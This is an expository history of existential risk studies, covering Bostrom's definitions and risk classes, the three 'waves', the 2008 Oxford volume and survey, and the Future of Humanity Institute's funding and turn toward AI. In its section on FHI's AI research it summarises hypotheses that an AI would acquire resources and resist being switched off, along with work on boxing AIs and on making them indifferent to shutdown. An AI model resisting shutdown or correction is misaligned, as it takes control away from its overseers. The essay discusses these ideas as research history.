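# How existential risk studies became an academic field, and what grouping AI with other risks did

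## What existential risk studies is and who has written its history

Existential risk studies is a small academic field that examines how humanity could die out or permanently lose its long-term prospects, and how people could prevent this. The field took shape in the early 2000s. Its researchers come from philosophy, physics, computer science, biology, law and public policy. They treat artificial intelligence (AI), engineered disease, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions as one subject, though most academics study these dangers separately.

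Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, found only a handful of centres that study several such dangers together. Focusing on one, such as climate change or nuclear war, is more common. The literature is also small. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and found 455 documents up to 2024 for the phrase "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". These counts are rough, because the first phrase also appears in articles about threats to a single industry, and such a search would miss much of the field's own work, which circulates as reports, forum posts and shared documents.

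### The basic terms

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The plainest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. The second half of the definition also covers outcomes that people survive. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, and in Bostrom's view a civilisation that carried on but stopped developing too early could count too. Applying the definition therefore requires a view of what humanity's potential is, and researchers disagree about that. Sundaram and Mani leave potential out and refer only to extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

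A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. The Black Death of the fourteenth century is one of the few past events that Sundaram and Mani think severe enough to qualify. The lower boundary is a matter of convention. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, proposed in 2016 the loss of a tenth of the world's population, and a group around the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp later raised this to a quarter. At the highest estimate, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of everyone then alive, which meets the first threshold but not the other two.

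Existential risks are usually understood as the extreme end of this wider class, and the same danger may or may not be existential depending on how severe it is. A nuclear war might kill a tenth of humanity and leave survivors who rebuild, but if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight for long enough, they might not rebuild.

Four other terms recur in the field's history. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that researchers and organisations in the area often talk about it in ways that do not fit so broad a description. In existential risk studies, the phrase has often referred specifically to the "control problem", which is how to build a machine that is much more intelligent than any person but has values that match human ones.

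Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, such as by extending life or raising intelligence. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) trace its modern form to socialist scientists in Britain after the First World War, and its current, mostly liberal and libertarian form to the end of the Cold War. Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, is one of the later transhumanists.

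Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good per unit of money or effort. It grew from about 2009 and focused at first on global poverty. Some members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The case for longtermism rests largely on how many people could live in the future. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years. On that figure, an action that cut the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives, averaged across the possible outcomes. This argument counts people who may never exist alongside people who already do, which many philosophers reject.

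### The main organisations

Four organisations matter most to the story.

- **2005:** Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. It closed in 2024.
- **2011:** Seth Baum, a risk scholar, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an independent think tank in the United States.
- **2012:** The astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge.
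- **2014:** The Future of Life Institute opened in the United States. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led its founding.

Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the Cambridge centre, date its launch to 2011. Feder gives 2012, as does The New Republic's *The Scientists Preparing for The Apocalypse*, a report from 2014, when the launch was still recent.

### Three waves

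Beard and Torres wrote the most widely used account of how the field developed, first published in 2020. They date the start of the field proper to Bostrom's 2002 paper, because earlier writers had mostly studied one danger at a time. They divide the research that followed into three "waves", which differ in their definitions, values, methods and ways of classifying risks.

The first, transhumanist wave of existential risk studies combined the hope of a posthuman future with total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so more happy lives are better than fewer. Someone who holds both views will regard wars and plagues as small matters next to any event that would prevent that future altogether. Researchers used a method older than these values, taking each danger separately and tracing it from trigger to outcome to find somewhere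 to break the chain. For example, a nuclear war starts firestorms, the soot rises into the stratosphere and dims the sun, harvests fail, and people starve. Beard and Torres object that this approach works only if few paths lead to disaster and researchers can model them simply.

The second wave came with effective altruism, which brought money, recruits and a method for choosing between causes. Its members ask how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. Once catastrophes are on one list, these tests can rank a less likely danger above a more likely one if fewer people are working on it and more progress seems possible. According to Beard and Torres, this is why many longtermists gave priority to the control problem in AI. They thought an extra researcher or dollar would achieve more there than in nuclear security or climate change, whether or not they thought AI was the most likely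 cause of a global catastrophe.

In the third wave, researchers turned from single hazards to the systems people depend on. In this systemic approach, they study how exposed and vulnerable societies are, and how their responses fail. In one version, published in 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre break a catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. For an asteroid strike, these would be the world's food supply, the dust cloud, and the lack of a way to deflect the asteroid. The food supply could also fail after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, so a measure that protects it helps against all three. Researchers in this wave also tend to be less attached to any single moral theory, and many of them care more about protecting people from present dangers than about what a distant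 posthuman future might contain.

Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not schools or social groups, that many scholars have moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before. Their own chapter shows that the scheme works better for classifying ideas than for classifying people. Bostrom is the central figure of the first wave, supplies a much-quoted calculation in the second, and appears among the classifiers of the third, where Beard and Torres complain that he still thinks in terms of hazards. In 2020, well after the third wave had begun, they also judged that a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority", were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

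Its numbering has also changed in retelling. Beard and Torres place Bostrom's early work in the first wave and treat the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons as forerunners. Sundaram and Mani put Bostrom's early work in the second wave, apparently because they count those scientists as the first. The original numbering is better because it separates the transhumanist beginnings from the arrival of effective altruism and its money.

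### Participants and outsiders

Nearly everyone who has told this history took part in it. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the Oxford institute's final report, was Bostrom's colleague there. Beard worked at the Cambridge centre. Torres wrote on existential risk from inside the field and later turned against much of it. In Singularity Weblog's *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Torres speaks about Bostrom's "narcissism" and the dangers of radical longtermism.

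Beard and Torres place themselves "squarely within the most recent paradigm" and hope their account will help the field stay coherent as it diversifies. Their position shows in the chapter's structure: the sections on the first two waves each end with the limits of that way of working, while the section on the third ends with lessons for the rest of the field. This doesn't make their scheme wrong, but a history in which each stage corrects the last and the final stage is their own deserves some suspicion. They also raise the possibility that researchers may have kept criticism of the field to themselves for fear that funds would go elsewhere. If so, the published record understates the disagreement.

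Other histories have their own practical aims. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) follow the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to signal the danger of global disaster. They want people now working to reduce the risks to learn from past successes and failures. Thomas Moynihan worked with the Oxford institute and wrote a book on how people came to believe that humanity could go extinct. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he describes looking for cases of clear progress in the history of ideas to counter historians who use the past to discredit the present.

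*Elites Against Extinction*, a fierce review of that book in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, pointed out that the word "eugenics" does not occur in the book's 424 pages, although eugenicists wrote a good deal about human extinction. The reviewer called the omission "obviously intentional", which is an inference, but the historical point has independent support. Bell and Taillandier show that J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, the two scientists they put at the origin of modern transhumanism, both advocated eugenics, and that Haldane saw changes in human reproduction as a way to keep humanity from going extinct.

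No historian or sociologist from outside the field seems to have written a full history of it. Bell and Taillandier, who are historians of political thought, come closest. They worked from published writings and the archives of a 1990s transhumanist mailing list. But their subject is transhumanism over a century, and they discuss existential risk only near the end, mainly through Bostrom. They explain where the ideas came from but say much less about how the centres hired, raised money or chose topics.

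Before them, Hecker (2018) claimed that *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a doctoral dissertation in politics at Cambridge, was the first systematic study of the field from the standpoint of political thought. Hecker found that political scientists had barely noticed existential risk research, and argued that the field's researchers overrated their own originality, because philosophers such as Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders had asked related questions about technology after 1945. The dissertation is more philosophical criticism than history. The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who discussed their own book on existential risk on the podcast The Good Robot, also write as critics. Woods came to Bostrom's work from research on extinction in the environmental humanities.

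Social scientists have looked more closely at the neighbouring AI safety community. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how it forms and spreads its beliefs through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Their work helps explain how existential risk and AI safety became entangled, but it does not cover researchers who studied volcanoes or food supplies in the same years.

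Even the outsiders have ties to the field or to one another. Bell examined Hecker's dissertation. Taillandier commented on Beard and Torres's chapter and, when *Cosmos-Politanism* appeared, held a post at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Hecker lists among the existential risk institutes. The names and most of the dates in these histories can be trusted because other records confirm them. But with so small a circle of writers, claims about why the centres chose their subjects, and what followed, need checking against grants, publications and the research itself.

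Those claims matter more for AI than for any other risk on the list. Virologists, climate scientists and arms-control experts had established fields before anyone spoke of existential risk, and they would have continued their work without the concept. Research on the dangers of advanced AI had no established field in 2002. What changed because AI was studied as one risk among several?

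## How AI came to share a list with biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change, 2000 to 2008

For most of the twentieth century, people who warned of global disaster usually warned of one disaster at a time. The physicists behind the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* wanted to control nuclear weapons, and their Doomsday Clock measured nuclear danger for its first fifty years. Environmental writers took up pesticides, population growth, the ozone layer and global warming, mostly in separate campaigns.

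The philosopher John Leslie was an early exception. His 1996 book *The End of the World* surveyed many ways humanity could die out, and most of those who later drew up lists had read it. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted its estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30%, and Bostrom sent readers to its first two chapters. A 2008 Oxford volume thanked Leslie for first interesting its editors in extreme risks.

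### Joy's three technologies

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that the new technologies of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology posed a different kind of threat from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Joy mainly used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things molecule by molecule, as the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined them in the 1980s.

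The three technologies had self-replication in common. A bomb explodes once, but a virus or a nanomachine that copies itself becomes about a million after twenty doublings. Joy added that governments had developed nuclear weapons, which required rare materials and closely guarded information. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and a small group with the right knowledge might soon be able to misuse them.

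This reasoning works well for viruses and nanomachines and less well for robots. Joy had to assume that robots able to copy themselves would soon follow the first intelligent robot. Yet two passages about other dangers had first alarmed him. In one, written by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski and quoted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, people grow so dependent on machines that they no longer dare switch them off. In the other, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robot industries would outbid people for energy and space. Neither passage is about a machine with badly chosen goals, which became the field's main worry about AI.

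Climate change could not have been on Joy's list, because greenhouse gases do not self-replicate and no small group can release enough of them to matter. His remedy, "relinquishment", was also specific to his three technologies. It meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, no longer seeking certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons.

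### Bostrom's four classes

A year later, Bostrom presented a draft of his own list in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology and other advanced technologies. Bostrom thanked Joy, among others, for discussions. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grouped dangers by their outcomes, whereas Joy had grouped them by how they work.

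Bostrom classified risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be "endurable" or "terminal" depending on whether those affected could recover. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and so, in his view, was a world war with conventional weapons. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He divided them into four classes, taking two of the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

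| Class | What happens | Hazards Bostrom listed |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we unknowingly live; badly programmed superintelligence; an engineered disease; a nanotechnology accident; physics experiments; natural disease; an asteroid or comet; runaway global warming |
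| Crunches | People survive but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources or ruined ecosystems; a world government or other static order that stops progress; genetic decline in intelligence; technology that proves too difficult |
| Shrieks | A posthuman world arises but contains only a sliver of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by a human mind copied into a computer; flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime |
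| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value | Evolution away from present values; conquest by extraterrestrials |

"Posthuman" here means far more intelligent, capable and long-lived than people are now. Each class also had a place for something nobody had foreseen.

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly from most to least probable, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, superintelligence fourth, engineered disease fifth and runaway warming last. Fourth place understates how much AI mattered to him, because flawed superintelligence appears again among the shrieks. Another shriek, the repressive regime, could also arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligent machine and chose its goals. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential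 disaster below 25%.

### Applying the definition to four hazards

Some hazards meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential, more easily than others.

In Bostrom's example of a superintelligence given the wrong goal, programmers ask a machine far more intelligent than any person to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. If a machine could do this, it would easily count as an existential risk, because either nobody would survive or the survivors would face an opponent much cleverer than they were. The only complication is that the machine is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so intelligent life from Earth would not strictly have died out. Calling the result an existential disaster therefore requires judging that a solar system full of calculation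 is worth very little.

Self-replicating nanomachines qualify as an existential risk just as easily. Bostrom described bacteria-sized robots that could feed on dirt or organic matter and eat up the biosphere. Nobody could live without a biosphere, so humanity could not recover.

To count as existential, an engineered plague would have to kill practically everyone, including people on remote islands, or leave survivors who never recovered. A virus that killed 99% of the people alive in 2002 would have left about 60 million, who might well have rebuilt. Bostrom therefore imagined a virus with very high mortality and a long latency, so that it could spread before anyone noticed. He also had a recent example of how someone might create a deadly virus by accident. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice had created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated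 mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

Of these risks, severe warming depends most on further events to become existential. Bostrom classed moderate warming as endurable, and even warming that ruined harvests and drove hundreds of millions of people from their homes would leave survivors. Warming could become existential in two ways. It might feed on itself until Earth resembled Venus, the last entry in Bostrom's list of bangs. Or ecological damage, the first entry in his list of crunches, might leave the world so depleted that people could not rebuild modern technology if a second disaster destroyed it. The second route requires a combination of disasters, and scholars who take the systemic approach would later complain that a list of separate hazards hides such combinations.

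Superintelligence and nanomachines may never be built, but if they were, the terrible outcome would follow almost from their description. Diseases and warming already exist, and the uncertainty is about how bad they could get. Because Bostrom defined existential risk by its outcome, only doubt about severity makes it hard for a hazard to qualify. Doubt about whether a technology can be built should instead lower the hazard's probability, but in 2002 nobody had a reliable way to estimate by how much. Hazards that people could so far only imagine could therefore qualify more easily than familiar ones.

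### Why transhumanists feared what they hoped for

Nanotechnology and superintelligence were also the technologies transhumanists had the highest hopes for. Drexler had promised plentiful, cheap goods and cures for almost any disease, and Kurzweil had promised near-immortality through merging with machines. Bostrom wanted people to have the chance to become posthuman. The same circle produced the warnings, and both the hopes and the fears depended on the belief that someone would soon build these machines.

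Joy's own history shows this. When he read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, it made him feel calm about the future. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, or not soon, and he turned to other things. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics at the scale of single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. By then he thought the machines it described were coming. Someone who believed they were impossible would have had no reason to hope for them or fear them.

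The second reason is that the power that made the technologies attractive also made them dangerous. A machine that could repair a body molecule by molecule could also take one apart, and an intelligence that could solve humanity's hardest problems could presumably defeat humanity if it had other aims.

Bostrom had a third reason, which came from his definition. He counted a posthuman future as part of humanity's potential, so he could not simply recommend giving up the technologies that might lead to one. He listed "technological arrest" as one of his crunches, so Joy's relinquishment could be an example of what Bostrom wanted to prevent if it were permanent and thorough enough.

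Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, so that vaccines, for example, come before new biological weapons. He called this "differential technological development." Applying it to AI, he concluded that getting superintelligence early was desirable. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could help them defend against nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He favored much stronger restraint for nanotechnology, and argued that in an extreme case a coalition of states might have to use force against a country that refused to accept controls.

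This argument for hurrying towards superintelligence depends on comparing the risks on the list, because a researcher worried only about AI would have had little reason to want it sooner. The field's founding paper treated AI both as a danger and as a hoped-for defence against the other dangers, so grouping them did not begin simply as a way to draw attention to AI's hazards.

### Rees's different emphasis

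Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject to a much wider readership in 2003 with *Our Final Century*, in which he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. He was not a transhumanist and had different priorities, which he summarised in the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's Oxford volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Rees divided the new dangers by who causes them. Some, which he called "threats without enemies", come from what billions of people do together, such as changing the climate and driving species to extinction. Others come from the growing power of individuals. Synthetic biology might allow one fanatic to make a lethal weapon, a danger he expected people to confront within ten to twenty years.

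Rees discussed climate change early in the foreword and at length. He thought policymakers should give the most weight to the worst case, a runaway process that would make much of the planet uninhabitable. He gave superintelligent machines a few sentences near the end, after drugs and brain implants, and advised keeping our minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction.

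Like Bostrom, Rees argued that a tiny probability of an enormous disaster deserves attention, and he compared the reasoning to buying insurance. They could therefore agree on which risks to list while disagreeing about which to rank highest.

### The Oxford volume and its two ways of grouping

Bostrom and Ćirković conceived *Global Catastrophic Risks* in Oxford in 2004, and Oxford University Press published it in July 2008. In *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2009) counted 25 authors, whereas earlier books on the subject each had one. The editors opened by asking whether a book on their topic made any more sense than one on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium".

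Bostrom and Cirkovic gave several reasons for grouping these risks together. Some hazards, including asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear wars, would do damage by cooling the climate. Many catastrophes would also do much of their harm by breaking down social order. Some risks share problems of method, because the mental habits that distort people's judgement of one rare disaster will probably distort their judgement of another.

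The editors' practical argument was that money and attention are limited, so priorities have to be set across risks. Anyone who looks at risks singly may fixate on whichever one has caught the public's imagination, or reduce one danger in a way that increases another. This is the strongest reason for including AI, because it holds even if AI has nothing in common with an asteroid. But setting priorities means comparing the risks, which requires probabilities. The editors conceded that there was no rigorous way to estimate these for many of the risks, and that analysts would have to rely on analogy and subjective judgement. They thought it would be "misplaced scientism" to leave such risks out, since some of the largest might be among them.

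The editors chose the risks by outcome and arranged them by cause. Their standard for inclusion was global catastrophic risk, which was looser than the standard Bostrom had set in 2002. Pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change could therefore be included without any argument about whether the survivors would rebuild.

For arranging, they sorted the hazards into three groups:

- **Risks from nature:** super-eruptions, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space.
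- **Risks from unintended consequences:** climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse.
- **Risks from hostile acts:** nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

The editors separated Joy's three technologies. They grouped AI with climate change, as a source of unintended harm, and biotechnology and nanotechnology with nuclear weapons. The grouping matters in practice because the remedy is better design if AI is mainly a danger of accidents, but control over who has it if AI is mainly a weapon. Yet the book's contributors could have put AI in either group, just as Bostrom had earlier listed nanotechnology both as a weapon and as an accident.

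The editors said the division was only for convenience. They pointed out that even an earthquake kills people largely because of where and how they have built their houses, and that the damage from a nuclear bomb depends partly on the wind. A list sorted by outcome is less arbitrary in this respect but gives little guidance about what to do.

Judgements about which hazards belonged on the list could change quickly. In 2002 Bostrom left out supervolcanoes because he thought they were too unlikely to end humanity. In 2008 he and his co-editor reported a theory that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 75,000 years ago, had brought humans close to extinction, leaving perhaps 4,000 alive.

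The book included climate change, but it fit awkwardly. The editors wrote that climate change posed no significant risk of global catastrophe for several decades and received a disproportionate share of the attention given to global risks. According to Baum, the climate chapter also argued that a catastrophe was unlikely any time soon and called the prevailing alarmism unhelpful. Rees's foreword, however, gave the opposite impression.

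The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the chapters on AI and on biases in judging risk. Baum summarised the AI chapter as saying that AI might eventually destroy humanity or, if its makers got it right, protect humanity from every other catastrophe. He was especially glad that AI and nanotechnology were included, because these "exotic" risks had no strong institutions behind them. The missing chapter he most wanted was one on biodiversity loss, which many scientists already studied.

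### The conference and its survey

Many of the contributors met in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008 for a conference that opened with the book's launch. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted it to increase academic interest in what it considered a neglected area. AI, nanotechnology and climate change each had one main lecture, while hazards from space had more than one.

The programme also included a sceptical view. In the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008), the social scientist Steve Rayner compared present-day predictions of catastrophe with medieval millenarianism and Melanesian cargo cults. He argued that such predictions now rest on claims to scientific authority but still come with the old demand that people reform before it is too late.

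At the same meeting, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, with three levels of harm for each hazard. The medians were as follows.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
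| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and omitting zeros would raise the medians. They also expected several biases, including people's tendency to give a higher total when a question splits a risk into parts and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. The text of the survey report doesn't give the number of respondents or their professions. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later described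 them as mainly academic experts, whose views might not be representative of experts in general. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably already consider the subject serious.

The survey is therefore good evidence of what people at the centre of the new field believed, though poor evidence of how likely these disasters were. Participants rated nanotechnology weapons and AI as tied for the most likely cause of extinction, and nanotechnology weapons as at least twice as likely as AI to cause the two lower levels of harm. At the time, nobody had built a molecular assembler, and most nanotechnologists had already distanced themselves from Drexler's version of their subject. AI usually comes far ahead in later estimates, but an observer in 2008 would have had little reason to predict that AI, rather than nanotechnology, would come to dominate the list.

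The ranking of risks also depended on the outcome. Respondents rated a natural pandemic the second most likely cause of a million deaths but almost the least likely cause of extinction, and its median fell by a factor of 1,200 between the first column and the last. The median for AI only halved, and it was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, as if respondents thought that an AI catastrophe on that scale would leave nobody alive. If the organisers had asked only about a million deaths, AI would have ranked near the bottom.

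The form did not list climate change, but several respondents added it, along with totalitarian world government and resource shortages, when the organisers invited them to name other risks. Respondents disagreed about what policymakers should do about AI and nanotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding such research, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would have the technologies first and could use them against other catastrophes.

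## Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: founder, money and research agenda

When the Future of Humanity Institute hosted the 2008 conference, it had three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. By 2019 it had around 40 staff and did more work on AI than on any other danger. The University of Oxford closed it in 2024.

Much of the detail comes from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg worked there from January 2006 until it closed, and he admits that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Ough interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg and other former staff for *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement, so most of the evidence comes from the institute's side.

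### The Extropians and James Martin

Bostrom, the institute's director, and Sandberg, one of his first researchers, had both belonged to the Extropians, a small online community of transhumanists that Bostrom joined in the 1990s. The name plays on "entropy", the tendency towards disorder, and members hoped that people could escape decay and live indefinitely. Yudkowsky, who wrote the AI chapter in the institute's 2008 book, also belonged, as did Drexler, the institute's nanotechnology expert, who joined it in 2011.

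Bostrom was interested in superintelligent machines well before he founded the institute. In a 1997 paper, he estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. Sandberg was especially interested in whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. Both men also had conventional qualifications. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, and Bostrom, who had studied philosophy, physics and neuroscience, was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty by 2003.

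The money came from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books. He saw the twenty-first century as "make or break", and in 2006 he produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Bostrom learned from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he made his case to the university's development office. Former staff tell of a dinner at which Bostrom sat next to Martin and won him over, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

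In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's institute for three years, through what is now the Oxford Martin School. Bostrom's institute was supposed to look for long-term questions that cut across the specific problems the school's other institutes worked on. This brief suited Bostrom, who had already put a dozen dangers on one list, and it did not commit him to any one of them.

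The institute was administratively part of the philosophy faculty. For its first years it shared an office building with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had a similar interest in ethical questions about policy and technology. The arrangement made sense when the institute was a group of four people led by a philosopher, but less so later, when most of its researchers were not philosophers.

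### Enhancement and academic respectability, 2005 to 2009

On its first website, in October 2005, the institute promised "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". In the same statement, it said its researchers would study how future technologies might change human beings, but it did not mention risk.

The Oxford group's first large project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The group took the part on improving thinking and memory. In 2006, Bostrom and his colleague Toby Ord also defended enhancement, a transhumanist cause, with an argument that any moral philosopher could assess. Their "reversal test", published in the journal *Ethics*, applies to people who object to raising human intelligence. If they also object to lowering it, they should explain why the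 present level is the best one. If they can't, they may simply prefer whatever already exists.

Sandberg writes that the staff felt strongly obliged to produce "academically legible" papers, and that they sometimes researched less relevant topics to pay the bills. The same pressure affected hiring, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels and had to understand a candidate's work. The institute was productive by ordinary standards, publishing 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007.

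Some people worried that this output lacked focus. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, someone from the institute blamed a shortage of unrestricted money, writing that "we have to chase academic funding pots", and hoped that private donors would not hold the less relevant work against the institute. The comment was partly an appeal for donations, so the writer may have exaggerated, but the explanation fits the early work. Bioethicists already argued about enhancement, so researchers could find journals, referees and grants for it, while there were almost none for existential risk.

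The institute gradually developed three interests: technologies that could transform the human condition, catastrophic and existential risks, and methods for thinking about very uncertain questions. AI belonged to the first two but was not yet a core part of the academic research. In 2007 the institute held a workshop on whole brain emulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap the next year. Institute staff had helped start the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. The forum LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI safety later took place, grew out of that blog.

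### How a chapter became *Superintelligence*, 2009 to 2014

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, the problem of machines that could improve themselves was much deeper than Bostrom had expected. The chapter grew into a research project and then replaced the original book. Oxford University Press published the result in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

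While he was writing the book, the institute shifted its research toward AI. By 2010 its work on enhancement was winding down. Sandberg says this was because the likely effects of enhancement over the coming years looked small next to those of AI and global catastrophes, and because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind spoke and participants received an early manuscript of the book. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

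Much of this research relied on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same things, such as gaining resources and preventing people from switching them off. If both are right, designers can't assume that intelligence will make a machine kind, and even a harmless-looking goal could lead it into conflict with people.

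The technical researchers looked for ways round this. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined whether people could control a powerful AI by isolating it and only letting it answer questions. Armstrong also worked on "indifference", which means adjusting a machine's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a particular event, such as its own shutdown. Many AI practitioners doubted that this work contained any real science. Institute staff responded partly by publishing at AI conferences, so they were still adapting their work to an academic audience, but now one in computer science.

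The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Work on nanotechnology had no comparable success at the institute, although nanotechnology had tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction in the 2008 survey. Drexler published a book on it in 2013, but his most influential work there may have been on AI, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies were more likely to build many specialised AI services than a single machine with its own goals, and that these services might provide most of the benefits with fewer of the dangers.

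### What the money did

The institute had several quite different kinds of funder. The amounts below are those that Sandberg reports.

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | Shared errors in the insurance industry's risk models |
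| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI research |
| By 2017 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy and training |

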